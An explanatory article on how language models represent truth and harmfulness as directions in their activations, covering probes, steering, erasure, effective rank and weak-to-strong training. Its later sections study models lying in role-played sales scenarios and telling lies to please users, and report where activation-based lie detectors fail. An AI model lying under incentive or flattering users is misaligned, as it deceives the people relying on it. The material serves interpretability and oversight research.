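# Shared truth representations and category-specific harm representations in language models

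## Directions, probes and weak labels

Several research groups report that language models internally represent the difference between true and false statements in much the same way whatever the statements are about. Others report that the internal representation of a request's harmfulness changes with the kind of harm. This contrast matters because people will have to train models whose answers they cannot fully check, and such training may preserve some of the behaviour they want better than the rest.

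### Activations and directions

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each list and adds it to that list, so a token's numbers after the tenth layer are its starting numbers plus the first ten layers' updates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, splits the update into two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately.

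An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer, so anyone who studies activations has to pick a layer and a token position. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave LLaMA3-8B short statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", one at a time and recorded the final token's activation at layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers. They chose the final token because earlier experiments by Marks and Tegmark had found information about a statement's truth there, and layer 12 because the activations of true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the scatter within each group.

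A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a property can vary along a direction in that space. We measure how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Attention and MLP blocks both begin with weighted sums of this kind, so later layers can read information laid out along a direction in a single step. This is one reason to expect a model to lay out useful information that way.

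The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features as directions. It owes much to a 2013 observation about word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues conclude that such claims have a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

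The accuracy of a linear probe can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to predict. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at predicting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model encoded the information along a direction, but the researchers' first labels didn't match it. A label as broad as "harmful" may also fail to match the features a model represents.

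### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler way to find a truth direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones. The other way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to labelled examples, and the probe classifies a statement as true when its score is above zero.

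Suppose a toy model with only two numbers per activation has processed eight statements, listed in the table below. The true ones average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 2). The first number, however, is noisy. Within each class its variance is 4.5, against 0.5 for the second number, perhaps because it also tracks the length of the sentence. A good probe discounts it. Dividing each entry of the difference by its variance gives (0.67, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 6). (The division suffices here because the two numbers vary independently within each class. In general one multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the result is known as the Fisher discriminant.)

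| Activation | Label | Score along difference of means (3, 2) | Score along probe (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | true | 22 | 18 |
| (0, 2) | true | 4 | 12 |
| (3, 3) | true | 15 | 21 |
| (3, 1) | true | 11 | 9 |
| (3, 0) | false | 9 | 3 |
| (−3, 0) | false | −9 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | false | 2 | 6 |
| (0, −1) | false | −2 | −6 |

With b set to −7.5, the probe classifies all eight statements correctly. The difference of means cannot do this with any cut-off, because the true statement at (0, 2) scores 4 and the false one at (3, 0) scores 9.

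AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, four true and four false statements form 16 true-false pairs. The probe ranks all 16 correctly, for an AUROC of 1, and the difference of means ranks 15 correctly, for 0.94. An AUROC close to 0 is as informative as one close to 1, because the direction then ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC near 1 on affirmed statements and near 0 on the same statements with "not" inserted. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a direction can score 1 on each of two topics and still need a different cut-off for each.

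A probe with 4,096 weights can separate a few hundred examples even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore report AUROC on examples they did not use to fit the probe. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, to see how much worse it does.

Noise-adjusted probes and the difference of means can perform very differently on real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared them on three models for truthfulness and sentiment. The best noise-adjusted probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60–0.89. In other data the two methods nearly agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine between their directions, which is 1 when they are parallel, as 0.98–0.99 for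 compassion on two models. For honesty it was 0.94 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. The "truth directions" that two studies report for a model may therefore be different vectors, which can account for part of any disagreement between the studies.

### What a model contains and what it uses

A high AUROC shows that someone with labels can recover a property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property. The probe may have detected something correlated with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers intervene on the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes.

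Steering means adding a direction to an activation while the model runs, usually scaled by a number that sets the strength. In the toy example, adding (3, 2) to the false statement at (0, 1) moves it to (3, 3), the position of a true one, and the same holds for the other three false statements. Moving the same statement an equal distance along the probe's direction puts it at about (0.6, 4.6), where no statement of either kind lies. The probe separates the classes well partly because it ignores a coordinate on which they differ, which makes it a poor guide for turning one class into the other. Sadeghi and Becker found this effect in practice: when both methods disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did.

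Erasure removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. For a direction w, the new activation is h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w. After (1, 6) is erased from the toy activations, some information about truth remains, and they still rank 11 of the 16 pairs correctly. Erasing (3, 2) leaves no such information, because the two classes then have the same average and, in this toy case, the same four positions. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for equalizing the class averages in real activations while changing the activations as little as possible. Afterwards, no linear classifier can do better than always naming the more common class, but *MANCE* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept if one class is more spread out than the other.

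If the model's behaviour changes after erasure, that is evidence that it was using the information, though erasure can also damage neighbouring concepts. If nothing changes, this shows little, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that successfully steering along one direction shows that this direction helps produce the output, but not how many others do. The set of all combinations of several independent directions is called a subspace, and its dimension is the number of those directions. Steering a model toward refusing requests with a single vector therefore does not show that refusal, or harm, has only one dimension.

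### Training on weak labels

Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding answers that human raters like, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when raters cannot, simulating the situation by having a small model supervise a large one.

Burns and colleagues first train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. Some of these weak labels are wrong, and the errors are harder to deal with than random noise because they depend on the example. A large model then trains on the weak labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. When the large model does better than its small supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They hoped for this result because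 a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels need only elicit that knowledge.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

It is 0 when the large model does no better than its supervisor, 1 when it does as well as a model with correct labels, and negative when it does worse than the supervisor. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, had the small version of GPT-2 supervise the medium version in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the larger model 0.750 after training on its labels, and the ceiling was 0.863. That gives

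PGR = (0.750 − 0.725) / (0.863 − 0.725) = 0.025 / 0.138 ≈ 0.181,

so the weak labels closed a little under a fifth of the gap. PGR needs to be read next to the raw scores. When Ye and colleagues combined the votes of several weak supervisors, the supervisors' score rose to 0.731 and the larger model's to 0.754, yet PGR fell to 0.174. The larger model had improved and its supervisors had improved more. A narrow gap also makes the ratio jumpy: here one extra point of accuracy for the larger model would have moved PGR by about 0.07.

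### Truth, honesty, harmfulness, harmlessness

Truth is a property of a statement, so "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true whoever says it. Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes to be true, which in terms of activations means what it internally represents as true. A model that learned an error from its training text can therefore repeat the error honestly. A model instructed to play a liar can deny that Bhopal is in India while its activations still represent the statement as true.

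The same distinction applies to harm. Harmfulness is a property of a request, while harmlessness is a property of a model that does not give harmful help. Ye and colleagues tested both whether a model could recognise unsafe prompts and how toxic its own text was. A model can recognise a dangerous request and answer it anyway, or refuse an innocent one. The harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, is therefore different from the refusal direction, which separates requests the model declines from those it answers. The two are easy to confuse in a well-behaved model because it declines most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones.

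Probes fitted to labelled statements or requests give evidence about how a language model represents truth and harmfulness. Developers want training to produce honesty and harmlessness, which also require the model to act on those representations. Some studies find that language models represent truth in the same way across topics but represent harm differently depending on the category. Does that make honesty easier than harmlessness to elicit from a strong model with weak labels?

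## What it means for a concept to be unified or split

Researchers can fit a separate direction for each kind of harm, or for each topic of true and false statements, and then check whether the categories share anything. They can compare the directions, test each one on the other categories, fit a single probe to all the data, or intervene on the model and observe its behaviour. Researchers have called concepts unified or split based on each of these checks, but the checks can give opposite results for the same activations.

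### Cosines between directions

The simplest way to check whether a concept is unified or split is to compute the cosine between each pair of category directions. If every cosine is near 1, the categories share a direction, and if every cosine is near 0, each category has its own. Many published values lie in between, and whether 0.3 counts as high depends on the cosine expected between unrelated directions.

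Random directions are a weak baseline for judging whether two concepts are related. In a space with d dimensions, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives this standard deviation as 0.016–0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 numbers per activation, so a cosine of 0.2 is at least ten standard deviations above chance. But directions for real concepts overlap more than random ones. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), which derived directions for 1,036 concepts from stories, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035. Two kinds of harm with a cosine of 0.2 may therefore have little more in common than warmth has with a typical concept in that set.

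Many studies compute the difference of means for every category against the same harmless requests, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did for most of the eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Anything peculiar to the harmless set, such as its tone or length, then enters every direction and raises all the cosines between them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, gives an idea of how large such effects can be. Its directions for different types of error were 88% aligned with a common incorrect-versus-correct direction. Randomly reassigning the errors to types still left 63% alignment, presumably because every direction was computed against the same correct answers.

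A low cosine can mislead too, because different vectors can have the same effect on a model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that made a model treat a codename as a function it already knew, such as dividing by four. Five training runs for the same function, with different random seeds, produced vectors with low cosines to one another.

### Weighting directions by the variance of the data

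Two probes can score every example almost identically and still have a cosine similarity near 0. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. A probe's weights on the low-variance directions barely affect its scores, so training leaves them nearly arbitrary, but they count as much as its other weights in the cosine similarity.

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

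cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have three independent coordinates with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the two probes have weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Their ordinary cosine is 1/26, or 0.04. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 1/1.25, or 0.80, because the probes differ only on the two coordinates that vary little.

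Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on ten truth and honesty datasets with Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other datasets. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in the AUROC of one on the other's data, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, yet a probe trained on statements true by definition reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, so the ordinary cosine mostly compared weights that had little effect on the probes' outputs.

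The fit is so close to a straight line for a mathematical reason, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out. Let s be the gap between the two class averages along a probe, measured in standard deviations of the scores within each class. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow normal distributions, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

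where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. When the best possible probe separates the classes very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine between the tested probe and that best probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off, and the two curves nearly cancel, leaving AUROC ≈ 0.5 + cos_Σ/√π. At s = 1 the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76, and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. Across three models and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth, the R² was at least 0.93 in every setting, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. It fell to 0.79 when a difference of means replaced the trained probe for the target data, which matters because many studies of harm and refusal use differences of means.

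A high Mahalanobis cosine and good transfer are essentially the same evidence of unity, so a study that reports both has not confirmed its result independently. Computing the cosine requires labelled examples from the target category, and anyone who has those can test the probe on them directly.

### Effective rank and an example with eleven directions

Effective rank, written K, is the smallest number of perpendicular components that account for a set share of the category directions. To find it, researchers stack the n directions as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, σ₁ to σₙ, from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value, its energy, is the amount of squared length that the directions together have along one component. For a chosen share τ, K is the smallest m for which

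(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ.

A K of 1 suggests that the categories share a single direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reports a K of 1 at τ = 0.95 in nearly every layer for 55 kinds of harm.

Now suppose eleven directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 between every pair. The energies are the eigenvalues of the 11 × 11 table of cosines, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Each row adds up to 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7, so the component along the average direction has an energy of 7. The energies add up to 11, because each direction contributes 1, so by symmetry the other ten components have 4/10 = 0.4 each.

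The top component therefore holds 7/11, or 64%, of the energy. Nine components hold 10.2/11, or 93%, and ten hold 10.6/11, or 96%, so K at 95% is 10. By this measure the concept is almost as split as it could be. Yet the average direction has a cosine of 0.80 with every category, because the sum of the eleven directions has a dot product of 7 with each of them and a squared length of 11 × 7 = 77, and 7/√77 = 0.80. Each category direction is 0.80 times a shared unit direction plus 0.60 times a unit direction of its own, and these separate directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

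To add probes to the example, suppose the two classes in each category lie four standard deviations apart along that category's direction, and the noise is equal in all directions. The AUROC formula then gives the last four rows of the table.

| Measure on the same eleven directions | Result | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| K at 60% of the energy | 1 | unified |
| K at 95% of the energy | 10 | split |
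| Cosine of the average direction with each category | 0.80 | mostly unified |
| AUROC of a category's probe on its own category | 0.998 | – |
| AUROC of the same probe on another category | 0.96 | unified |
| AUROC of the average direction on any category | 0.99 | unified |
| AUROC of a new probe for one category after erasing the average direction | 0.96 | split |

K also depends on how many categories the researchers chose. If the pairwise cosines stay at 0.6, going from 11 to 55 directions raises K at 95% from 10 to 49, while the average direction's cosine with each category only falls from 0.80 to 0.78. For K to be 1, the pairwise cosines among the 55 directions would have to be about 0.95. Unequal lengths can lower K instead. If 11 directions are all perpendicular but one is 15 times as long as the rest, that one holds 96% of the energy, so K is 1.

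Estimation error alone could also produce the eleven directions. Suppose researchers estimate a single true direction eleven times from small samples. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.775 with the true direction and the errors are independent, any two estimates have a cosine of 0.775², or about 0.6. To rule this out, *From Stories to Features* estimated each concept's direction twice, from separate halves of its stories, with 500 stories per pole in each half. Each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times what its own estimation error could explain. Few harm studies have had that much data. Shah and colleagues, for example, used ten prompts for each kind of harm.

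### Transfer and joint training

Testing whether a probe trained on one category transfers to another is more practical than comparing directions. Success shows that the two categories share something a probe can use. Failure is harder to interpret, because the categories may share a direction that the probe did not learn. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. True statements lie at (1, 1) if affirmed and (1, −1) if negated, and false ones at (−1, −1) if affirmed and (−1, 1) if negated. A probe trained on affirmed statements will learn the direction (1, 1), because both numbers are equally informative in its training data. It will give every negated statement a score of 0, which is no better than guessing. The direction (1, 0) sorts all four kinds correctly, but the affirmed statements gave the probe no reason to prefer it.

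In this example, (1, 0) is the general truth direction and (0, 1) is the polarity-sensitive one, as Bürger and colleagues propose. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same four points can be described differently. Affirmed statements vary along one axis and negated statements along the other, so the model has a separate truth direction for each, and the general direction is just their sum. The data from these two categories cannot settle which description is better. A joint probe, trained on all the categories together, would work perfectly in either case, so its success does not show that the categories lack directions of their own.

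With more categories, a joint probe can still succeed without any common feature. The sum of eleven perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.30 with each. If the classes in each category are four standard deviations apart, that sum has an AUROC of 0.80. If they are 20 apart, the AUROC is above 0.999, so a joint probe would look excellent on eleven unrelated categories. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured separations above 20 in every dataset they studied. These separations are probably too high, since the same examples were used to choose the best direction and to measure the separation, but the problem also arises at much smaller separations.

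A better test is to train on all the categories but one and test on the one left out. If the eleven directions are perpendicular, a probe along the sum of ten is perpendicular to the eleventh and performs at chance. If each pair of directions has a cosine of 0.6, the sum of ten has a cosine of 0.75 with the eleventh, and at a separation of four standard deviations the AUROC is 0.98. Bürger and colleagues tested their general truth direction this way, leaving out one topic at a time. The result still depends on which categories are included, because a left-out category that closely resembles one of the others is easy to classify.

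In their truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts were near chance on lies told to please a user, while a probe trained jointly on all the datasets did well on every one. They concluded that general truth directions exist. The result shows that some direction classifies all their datasets, but it leaves open whether the model has a common feature along that direction. They suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific directions.

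### Erasure and steering

If a concept had only one dimension, erasing its direction would reduce new probes to chance accuracy. Accuracy well above chance suggests that the concept has more dimensions. In the table, a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.96 after the average direction is erased, because each category keeps its own part. But, as with any probe, the remaining accuracy may come from something correlated with the concept, such as style or subject. The harm probes of Shah and colleagues had an effective rank of 1, yet new probes averaged about 0.87 accuracy after erasure, compared with 0.90 before.

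One can learn more by testing whether the information left after erasure transfers to other topics. After Bürger and colleagues erased both of their truth directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics, so the surviving information was mostly topic-specific. Testing erasure on held-out examples also matters. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, erasing three directions cut a probe's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them. When the directions were found on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

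Steering experiments suggest that different refusal directions share a causal effect. Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4–0.6 between their refusal directions, but steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The eleven-direction example shows why one would expect this. Steering along any category's direction in that example also moves the activation 0.80 as far along the shared direction, so similar effects are compatible with substantial differences between the directions. The outcome measured, whether the model refused, was also coarse, and the wording of the refusals did differ with the direction.

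Categories can also share a direction that is useless for steering. In the medical study, the error directions were 88% aligned with a shared axis, but steering along it lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points. Ying and colleagues likewise found that their general truth direction slightly weakened a model's preference for correct answers, while most of the domain-specific directions strengthened it. Based on these results, someone could call truth unified for monitoring false statements but split for steering a model toward true answers.

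### The choice of categories

All these measures take the categories as given. Bürger and colleagues found a single truth direction in affirmative statements grouped by topic. Adding negated statements brought in a second direction, but adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" brought in no significant third, so they claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. The same statements can also be divided by context, such as whether a user is pressing for a particular answer, and Ying and colleagues found much worse transfer between contexts than between kinds of fact. Researchers studying the same model could therefore report a unified concept if they compare topics and a split one if they compare contexts.

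Truth and harm are hard to compare when studies control for topic differently. Truth studies typically compare true and false statements on the same topic, so the topic cancels out. If a study instead compares requests about weapons, fraud and hate speech with one general set of harmless requests, the direction it finds for each category combines a part for harm in general with a part for the category's topic. If the harm part makes up 60% of each direction's squared length and the topic parts are perpendicular to one another, every pair of categories has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.6, even though the model represents harm the same way in all of them. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic would remove the topic part and raise the cosines to 1.

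## Evidence for a shared truth subspace

Negated statements were an early problem for the idea that language models have a truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and it was accurate on new topics. But its training statements were all affirmative, and it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated ones. They concluded that it had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

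Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a linear probe trained on both affirmed and negated statements about one topic could classify both kinds on other topics, while a probe trained only on affirmed statements failed on negated ones. They left open whether the first probe had found a single truth direction that holds for both kinds of statement or a compromise between two separate directions, one for each kind.

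### An equation with two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues answered this question with a simple equation for the activations. They started from six sets of affirmed statements, about the locations of cities, Spanish translations, the symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. The largest set had 1,496 statements and the smallest 164. Inserting "not" into every statement gave them six more sets. They then approximated LLaMA3-8B's activation a for the last token of each statement as

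a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the set the statement belongs to, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every topic. t_G is the general truth direction, because going from a false statement to a true one always adds 2t_G. t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, because the same step adds 2t_P for affirmed statements and subtracts it for negated ones. For four statements about Bhopal, the equation gives:

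| Statement | τ | p | τp | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Bhopal is in France | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Bhopal is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product τp is +1 for both sentences that mention India and −1 for both that mention France. It depends only on whether the sentence names the right country, regardless of whether it contains "not". The polarity-sensitive direction may therefore reflect a learned association between Bhopal and India, which the model has to combine with the "not" to determine whether the whole statement is true.

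To find t_G and t_P, Bürger and colleagues minimized the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations, using equally many statements from each set. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Let D_A be the difference of means (true minus false) for affirmed statements, averaged over the topics, and D_N the same for negated statements. If half the statements in each set are true, the solution is

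t_G = (D_A + D_N) / 4 and t_P = (D_A − D_N) / 4.

Up to scale, then, the general truth direction is just the average of the two differences of means.

The equation also explains why the early classifiers failed. For affirmed statements p is always 1, so it reduces to

a ≈ μ + τ (t_G + t_P).

Only the sum t_G + t_P affects these activations, so a probe trained on them has no way to separate the two vectors and learns the sum. Now apply that sum to negated statements, where the true ones differ from the false ones by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores is

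2 (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2 (|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The gap is zero if t_G and t_P are equally long, as in the earlier example with two numbers per activation. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. In LLaMA3-8B, the direction learned from affirmed statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones well, whereas t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98.

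### What remains after subtracting the topic means

The equation describes differences within a topic. Before estimating the truth directions, Bürger and colleagues subtract the mean activation of each set of statements, using separate means for a topic's affirmed and negated statements. This removes the average differences between topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and the overall shift caused by adding "not". The topics share the way activations change when a statement goes from false to true, but true statements about different topics can still be far apart in activation space.

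Centring removes most of the variation in the activations. To count the truth dimensions, Bürger and colleagues averaged the centred activations of the true and false statements in each set separately, then found the principal components of these averages, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. With both polarities included, two components explained more than 60% of the variance in the averages. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had one of 0.97 with t_P. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

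A classifier that works on raw activations needs a cut-off that holds across topics. Bürger and colleagues built one that combines t_G with a direction separating affirmed from negated statements, because the two need slightly different cut-offs. It still misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false. True and false statements about cities separated perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of 1, but the cut-off learned from the other topics was in the wrong place.

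For affirmed statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance, which also leaves plenty of room for topic-specific directions. By the same calculation as for the eleven directions, this corresponds to a cosine of 0.52 between the six topics' differences of means, if they are equally long and equally similar to one another. This is within the 0.4–0.6 range that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions, so by this measure truth looks no more unified than refusal. But the comparison is rough, because Joad and colleagues used the same harmless requests for every refusal direction, which raises their cosines, while estimation error lowers the cosines between topics.

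### Tests on new topics and new kinds of sentence

The stronger evidence for a shared direction comes from transfer across topics. When Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time, the general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on nearly every omitted topic. The classifier built on it was 93.9% accurate on omitted topics, and an ordinary logistic probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%. Such transfer could make weak labels on one topic useful on another.

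The tests also included kinds of sentence missing from the training data, namely conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …") and disjunctions with "or". A direction fitted to affirmed statements about cities worked on affirmed scientific facts but not on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, even though the training data still contained neither. Adding those as well made little further difference. On statements translated into German, the classifier's accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than on the English originals.

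The model does seem to have an additional truth-related direction for compound sentences. After erasure, the new probe for cities failed on other topics when trained only on affirmed and negated statements. When Bürger and colleagues added conjunctions to its training data, it worked again on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. The additional direction explains little of the variance and adds little accuracy, so it doesn't undermine the two main directions.

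Affirmed and negated statements alone cannot show whether the model has t_G and t_P or a separate truth direction for each polarity. Bürger and colleagues favor t_G and t_P because true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P. If the model classified every statement as affirmed or negated and then used the matching truth direction, the comparisons should have separated along t_P too. The result also fits the idea that t_P reflects learned associations, since a model has probably not memorized which of two arbitrary numbers is larger.

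Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. The base model was trained only to predict text, so a plane like this can arise without training to follow instructions.

### Lies that a model generated

All of these statements came from researchers, and a model that merely reads a false statement is not lying. Bürger and colleagues therefore prompted LLaMA3-8B with 26 role-playing scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and a buyer asks about bugs. In one version the house has no infestation, and in the other it has hidden termites and the agent badly needs a sale. The model gave four replies to each version, 208 in total. Bürger sorted them by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

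The classifier based on t_G, trained only on simple factual statements, was 93.8% accurate on these 104 replies. A difference-of-means probe reached 90.5%, but the logistic probe, which had been slightly better on new topics, fell to 79%. The main problem was its direction, which had an AUROC of about 0.86 on the replies, compared with about 1.00 for t_G. Probes with similar accuracy on new topics can therefore differ widely in accuracy in a new context. Bürger and colleagues suspect that learning the direction separately from the cut-off helps the direction generalize.

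It is less clear how well the classifier detects lies. Half of the replies were ambiguous or didn't fit the scenario, and the classifier was only 59% accurate on the 18 ambiguous lies. It might also have detected the incentive to lie instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked this on honest replies given despite an incentive, and the classifier was 82% accurate, but there were only six such replies. The scenarios were also fairly easy in one respect, because the prompt states that the house has termites and the model can compare its reply with that statement.

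In later tests, activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie (Cooney 2026, *Did you lie?*), and Ying and colleagues' probes for plain facts were near chance on lies told to please a user. The 94% figure is good evidence that t_G transfers from factual statements to a set of role-played lies, but one shouldn't expect similar accuracy on lies in general.

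### How a truth direction could arise from predicting text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that base models, which learn from text without truth labels, represent truth because it helps them predict the next words. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for instance, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict what follows.

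They looked for this pattern in about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is weaker support than it seems, because an event is labelled "false" when the article reports that it did not happen. The sentence "The minister did not resign" can be true even though the resignation is labelled false. The corpus therefore shows that denials cluster, but not that false statements do.

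Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether such clustering would be enough to produce a truth direction. They generated sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can predict the last token better if it works out from the first pair which case it is in. With many possible attributes, the gain approaches

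H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on that token. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, so even rare falsehoods create some incentive.

Their simplest model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. During training, it learns to add the memorized attribute and subtract the subject whenever it sees a subject, and to add the matching subject and subtract the attribute whenever it sees an attribute. After "France, Paris", these contributions cancel if they are equally large. After "France, Rome", they don't cancel, which leaves plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome.

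The leftovers differ for every false pair, so they produce a truth direction only after normalization, which rescales an activation to a fixed length. Suppose the activation for the attribute token also contains two parts of length 1, one for the token itself and one for its position in the sequence, and that all the parts are perpendicular. If the pair is true, the activation has only these two parts, and its squared length is 2. If the pair is false, and each leftover also has length 1, the squared length is 6. Rescaling the activation to length 1 makes the position part 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for the false one. Any cut-off between these two numbers separates true from false, whichever fact the pair is about. Before normalization the position part was 1 in both cases, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could have separated true pairs from false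 ones.

The rescaling also improves the model's predictions. A true pair produces a shorter activation, so normalization enlarges the prediction for the next attribute and makes the model more confident. After a false pair, the model becomes less confident, which is appropriate because the next attribute is likely to be random.

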